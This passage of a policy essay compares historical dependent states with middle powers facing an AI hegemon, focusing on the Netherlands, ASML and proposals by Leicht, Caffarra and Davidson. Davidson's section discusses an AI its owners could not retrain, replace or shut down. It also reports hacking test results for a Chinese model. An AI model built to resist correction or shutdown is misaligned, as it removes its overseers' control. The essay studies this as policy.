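Recognition by other states best distinguishes the dependent states that regained sovereignty from those that did not, though eight cases chosen as examples cannot prove a rule. Recognition gave other governments a reason to object to annexation, but they could withdraw it when a stronger power wanted them to, as happened with Korea. An army was a less reliable protection, since Hyderabad had one and was still annexed, while the sheikhdoms barely had one and became independent. Economic dependence did not always prevent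 a state from regaining sovereignty. Cuba got rid of the Platt Amendment even though it relied on a single customer for its exports.

The sheikhdoms are the exception on recognition, and they show how much depends on the departing patron. When Britain withdrew, it refused to recognise the Indian princely states, but it urged the sheikhs to form a state and recognised it at once. Geography also helped the sheikhdoms. India surrounded Hyderabad, while the sheikhdoms had a coast and lay between Iran and Saudi Arabia, neither of which wanted the other to have them. The norm against conquest was also stronger by 1971.

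In most successful cases, the patron's weakness or change of policy created the opportunity, and the dependent state's choices affected how well it used that opportunity. The Gulf rulers had quarrelled for generations, but Abu Dhabi and Dubai agreed to form a union in February 1968, a month after Britain announced it would withdraw from the Gulf. India's princes were offered a federation twelve years before British rule ended, and they spent the first four of those years arguing over the terms.

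## Which of these lessons hold if one state dominates AI?

Most dependent states got their chance at independence when their patron weakened or changed its mind. A state with a lasting lead in AI might never be forced to let its dependents go. But dependent states had other protections, and an AI lead would weaken some of those protections more than others.

### What protected dependent states

Patrons left some power to local rulers because direct rule was expensive. AI would make supervision cheap. If it could also collect taxes and police the streets, the hegemon would need fewer local officials, and they would lose the bargaining power that India's princes had. But even if ruling a distant country were cheap, a hegemon whose machines make nearly everything might want little from it and simply neglect it.

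Albania could defy Moscow because it had a rival patron, an option no country would have under a single AI hegemon. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, showed that even two AI leaders would not always offer that option. If both guard frontier models like weapons, other countries must pick one patron and prove that they can keep its secrets. If both export AI as a commodity, a country with enough revenue can deal with both. The United States might also restrict its best models while China gives away weaker ones. A country that chose the Chinese models could then find that it needed the better American ones.

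Clients also had leverage when they held something the patron needed, such as Portugal's air base in the Azores. CFR, an American think tank, expects some countries to keep leverage by dominating an input that AI requires. An AI lead might make such an input more valuable at first, because the leader would want more of it. The input might later become worthless if the leader's AI designed a substitute, and Leicht concedes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that "bottlenecks can be blown open".

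Finland escaped occupation in 1944 partly because conquering it would have killed soldiers Stalin needed elsewhere. Autonomous weapons could spare an attacker those losses. Nuclear weapons would probably still deter such an attacker, but most middle powers have none.

If the hegemon's lead in AI keeps growing, this would weaken the hope of outlasting the patron more than it would weaken the other lessons. Even then, a strong state can change its policy, as the United States did in 1934 when it gave up its right to intervene in Cuba despite being far stronger. A country under an AI hegemon would have to hope for a similar change, and it would have little influence over the hegemon's politics.

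### The Netherlands between two close rivals

The Netherlands has no frontier AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Demand for those chips is growing fast. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites a projection that AI chips will take 60% of the output of one of the most advanced production processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Puel (2026) argues in *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* that Europe holds the key to the AI race but has so far done little with it.

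Suppose the United States and China stay within months of each other in AI. Both want machines from the Dutch company ASML, but the Dutch have not been free to sell to both. Since 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China. Washington could also block sales itself, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. China can apply pressure too. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of chips, and in November the Dutch minister suspended his order.

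A Dutch embargo on the United States would also work slowly. Chip factories could keep using their existing machines, although they would lose access to ASML's parts and engineers. The first factories affected would mostly be in Taiwan and South Korea. An American company can switch off a model within hours, so the Dutch might go months without it before the embargo hurt anyone in Washington.

The other supplier helps the Dutch only if they are willing to use it. Semafor's *European tech leaders more worried about US than China* reports that European countries seem unlikely to embrace Chinese models, even though their main worry is dependence on America.

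### The Netherlands under a decisive American lead

If American systems pulled so far ahead that the second-best model was no substitute in defence or research, ASML would still give the Dutch leverage at first, because the leader would want more chips. The Dutch would lose that leverage once American AI helped to design a replacement for ASML's machines. ASML took about two decades to develop EUV. Nobody knows how much AI could shorten that, and engineers would still have to build the factories.

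Some researchers who expect a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, call siding with one superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its own AI and avoids a ruinous war with its rival. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Even if all three happened, the client would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty.

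This argument assumes that access to AI outweighs everything else in world politics, which may not be true if progress levels off. A patron might also leave a client some autonomy even if the client has no recourse. Britain let the Nizam of Hyderabad run much of his state's internal affairs because that suited it, though he had no court to appeal to. But he kept that power only as long as Britain allowed it, and the Netherlands would be in the same position.

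The scores in the table are judgements. "High" means the Dutch government could mostly decide for itself, and "low" means it would usually need American consent.

| Domain | Close rivals | Decisive American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | High: the Dutch choose their own governments | Medium: elections continue, but a party that Washington distrusts may look too risky |
| Economic policy | Medium: free in most areas, but not in chip exports | Low: technology rules and exports depend on American approval |
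| Foreign policy | Medium: room to disagree, though less over China | Low: open opposition could cost the country its AI |
| Defence | Medium: its own forces, with American jets and nuclear protection | Low: its forces cannot fight well without American AI |
| Public speech | High: open criticism of both leaders | Medium: the law stays the same, but officials and companies grow careful |
| Ability to leave | Medium: costly, with weaker models to fall back on | Low: nothing comparable to switch to |

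The political system scores medium in the second column because a hegemon might not care who governs the Netherlands. Moscow insisted on communist rule in its satellites but let Finland keep its parliament.

### Leicht's two plans

Anton Leicht, who co-wrote the warning about "technological vassalage" in *Foreign Affairs*, wants middle powers to strike a bargain before the gap widens. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he proposes that they offer sites, money and electricity for American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. He thinks Washington would find this deal hard to break because it would lose computing power that was already paid for. He also argues that countries should build up bottlenecks of their own, such as chip equipment or advanced manufacturing. He acknowledges that the bargain would involve "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and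 "geopolitical submission".

In June 2026, days after the American directive on Anthropic's models, *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) set out what allied democracies would need to build a frontier model themselves. Leicht estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and calls his figures informed guesses.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
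| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters and regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, many of them hired from American companies | 65 |
| Buying up parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power to use while the data centres go up | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. For them, $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of their combined output. The Netherlands' share would be roughly $6 billion.

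Leicht calls access deals and mutual dependence "our best shot", but considers an allied model the only sure protection if frontier systems give their owners a decisive advantage and no ally can rely on the United States. In a podcast interview with Tom Reed that month, he ranked integration into the American supply chain first and treated the allied model as a fallback, though he doubted that anyone would pay for it. He rejects the cheaper compromise of a model that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that such a model would be no use if Washington restricts access, and that importing would be cheaper if it doesn't.

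Allies would find it hard to try one plan and then the other. Leicht expects the cost of the allied model to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If allies took two and a half years to discover that access deals had failed, the allied model would cost them about $1 trillion. Both plans also rely on EUV machines for leverage. Leicht would threaten to withhold the machines to protect the supply of American chips that the allied project would need, and he acknowledges that the allies could not then use them to bargain for access.

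### Caffarra's objection

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, rejects the bargain altogether. She attacked a later essay by Leicht in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). By her account, Leicht's essay proposes that America build the models while Europe contributes its factories and industrial knowledge. In November, she called this "a narrative of vassalage" in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026).

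She argues that a model built into a manufacturer's systems would have to read its designs, trade secrets, prices and customer contracts. Profits go to the side with better alternatives, and a factory that runs on one model no longer has any. A contract would not help for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. She points to app stores in Europe, where developers expected fair treatment because the stores needed apps. But there were two stores and two million apps, so the stores did not depend on any one developer.

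The East India Company's record supports her doubts about contracts, since the Company was interfering in the Nizam's government within four years of promising not to. But Caffarra also says that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the American frontier and that European companies are adopting them. If so, a factory does have an alternative, as long as it keeps its data in a form another model can use. Regulation can also help, but slowly. The European Union did not make Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone until 2024, sixteen years after Apple opened its own.

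Leicht and Caffarra therefore disagree largely about how good the second-best model will be. If it is good enough to run a factory, Europe doesn't need to make the concessions Leicht would accept. Otherwise, refusing the American model leaves European manufacturers with worse tools than their competitors.

### Alignment from strength

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with one superpower as a reasonable choice for some countries. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. The Emirates used their money and energy to obtain investment and access to advanced models, and Chatham House calls them "a valued partner, not a vassal state". It warns that the junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's rules, and advises putting the terms in writing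 and keeping a way out.

The Emirates' bargain resembles their rulers' promise in 1892 to deal with no government but Britain's. G42, the Emirati company building the Stargate site, promised to remove Chinese equipment and accepted American rules on security, exports and customers. The Emirates can still trade with China in other goods and could end the arrangement, though not without losses, so it is fair to call them a partner. But they received no special treatment in June 2026, when their users lost access to Anthropic's newest models along with everybody else.

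### Davidson's plan to bind the leader

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks middle powers should use their leverage before it disappears. He argues that they should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces, and be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if the United States refuses. Davidson admits this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

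Such a threat would be difficult for the Netherlands, for example, because it depends on the United States for its fighter jets and nuclear protection, and ASML needs the American light sources. Washington could punish the Dutch long before a Chinese factory could use the new machines.

In the second stage of the plan, middle powers would insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. They could still fall far behind economically, but they would be safe from conquest. Davidson's idea is to make this promise impossible to break, whereas earlier patrons broke similar ones, as Moscow did when it interfered in Finnish politics despite the 1948 treaty.

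Davidson acknowledges the main objection, which is that the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to a machine. Foreign governments could hardly verify that the United States had lost this control, because they would need to know whether the AI would win a fight against its owners. He therefore expects at best a gradual handover, and suggests starting with smaller demands, such as publishing the rules that govern the government's AI and designing military AI to obey international law. These demands are more realistic, but a later American government could reverse the concessions.

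He also thinks access alone might be enough. Most factories, skilled workers and trusted brands are outside the United States, and they may earn more from AI than its developers do.

### Keeping an exit

A company cannot guarantee access if its government forbids it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the June directive took effect. A promise from the American government would be worth more, especially if the other country held something as security. American data centres on its soil could serve this purpose, as American bases did for Turkey in 1975.

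Building domestic computing capacity takes time and still depends on imported chips, although a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, so quick permits matter more than cheap power. Most countries have little capacity to start with. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the other six G7 countries together have about 7% as much AI computing capacity as the United States.

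Running the computers at home doesn't remove the need for updates either. The head of France's cybersecurity agency estimated that French-run cloud services built on Google's and Microsoft's technology could last six to twelve months without updates from the two American companies. Since September 2025, European law has given cloud customers the right to switch providers, and from January 2027 it will ban switching charges. A ministry can use that right quickly only if it has kept its data and software portable.

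An open-weight model is the cheapest insurance against losing access to the dominant state's AI. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that British and American testers examined in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on two servers with eight top-end chips each, though serving a whole civil service would take many more. K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking. On a test with 41 software flaws, the best closed models averaged 20 of the most serious kind of break-in, while K3 achieved none. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. A country could use K3 to draft letters and sort applications, but it would have much less protection against an attacker with a better model.

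Pooling resources spreads the cost, but members can defect. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members data centres or exemptions if they leave an allied project. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to him, suggests that middle powers jointly use their control of supply bottlenecks to bargain for access to AI models, which would cost much less than building one. The pool would include Dutch EUV machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and Norwegian energy. Members would still have to resist American pressure to defect. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes joint research into different approaches to AI, which might lower the cost of catching up but could equally fail.

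A country can also combine suppliers, as Japan does with American cloud services and its own Japanese-language models. Chatham House warns that this takes skilled staff and may make every supplier's government suspicious. Portable data, some domestic computing and a downloaded model would together keep basic services running after a cut-off, but they would do little for a country whose competitors all have much better AI.

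### Reasons to doubt the warning

The case for AI vassalage depends on one state having a lead that lasts and matters. If companies in several countries sell similar models, customers can switch between them, and their dependence stays commercial. Silicon Continent finds strong lock-in among chip makers but none among models. That would be the best combination for the Netherlands, which sells chipmaking equipment and buys models.

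A lead of a few months may also matter little. In the interview with Reed, Leicht himself gave the example of a new material that American companies discover a few months before European ones. If a product takes 24 months to reach the market anyway, the head start makes little difference. He expects such a lead to matter more as AI speeds up research and manufacturing.

The effect of a lag depends on how fast the leader grows. An economy six months behind another on the same growth path is about 2% poorer when growth is 5% a year and about 18% poorer when growth is 50%. The percentage gap widens only if growth accelerates or the follower falls further behind.

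The follower might well do so. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Analysts expected the four largest American cloud companies to invest $665 billion in 2026 alone, more than the cost of Leicht's whole four-year project. But those companies need a return on that money, so they have a strong reason to sell abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, argues that middle powers can still lead in putting AI to use.

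### Does "AI vassal" fit any country today?

No country is yet an AI vassal, if the word means that a government takes orders because it depends on another state's AI. There are no reports that Washington won concessions from its allies through the June directive or the dispute over Britain's testers. Most countries are customers of foreign AI, and a growing number are vulnerable to coercion.

Weak regulation of AI is poor evidence of obedience to a dominant state. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to evaluate their models. Some governments may fear Washington, but others may want investment or think voluntary rules are enough.

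The Netherlands today most resembles Japan under American protection. It chooses its own governments, criticises its protector and can legally leave the alliance, but it has limited its trade with China under American pressure. That pressure depends more on older ties, such as defence and chip technology, than on access to AI models.

If the United States had a decisive lead, the nearest precedent would be an Indian princely state, which governed itself at home but had little say in defence or foreign policy and no safe way to leave. Finland would be a less useful guide, because it had western customers and an army that Moscow had failed to defeat. The Dutch would still have one advantage over the princes, because their elected government would not need foreign help against its own people.
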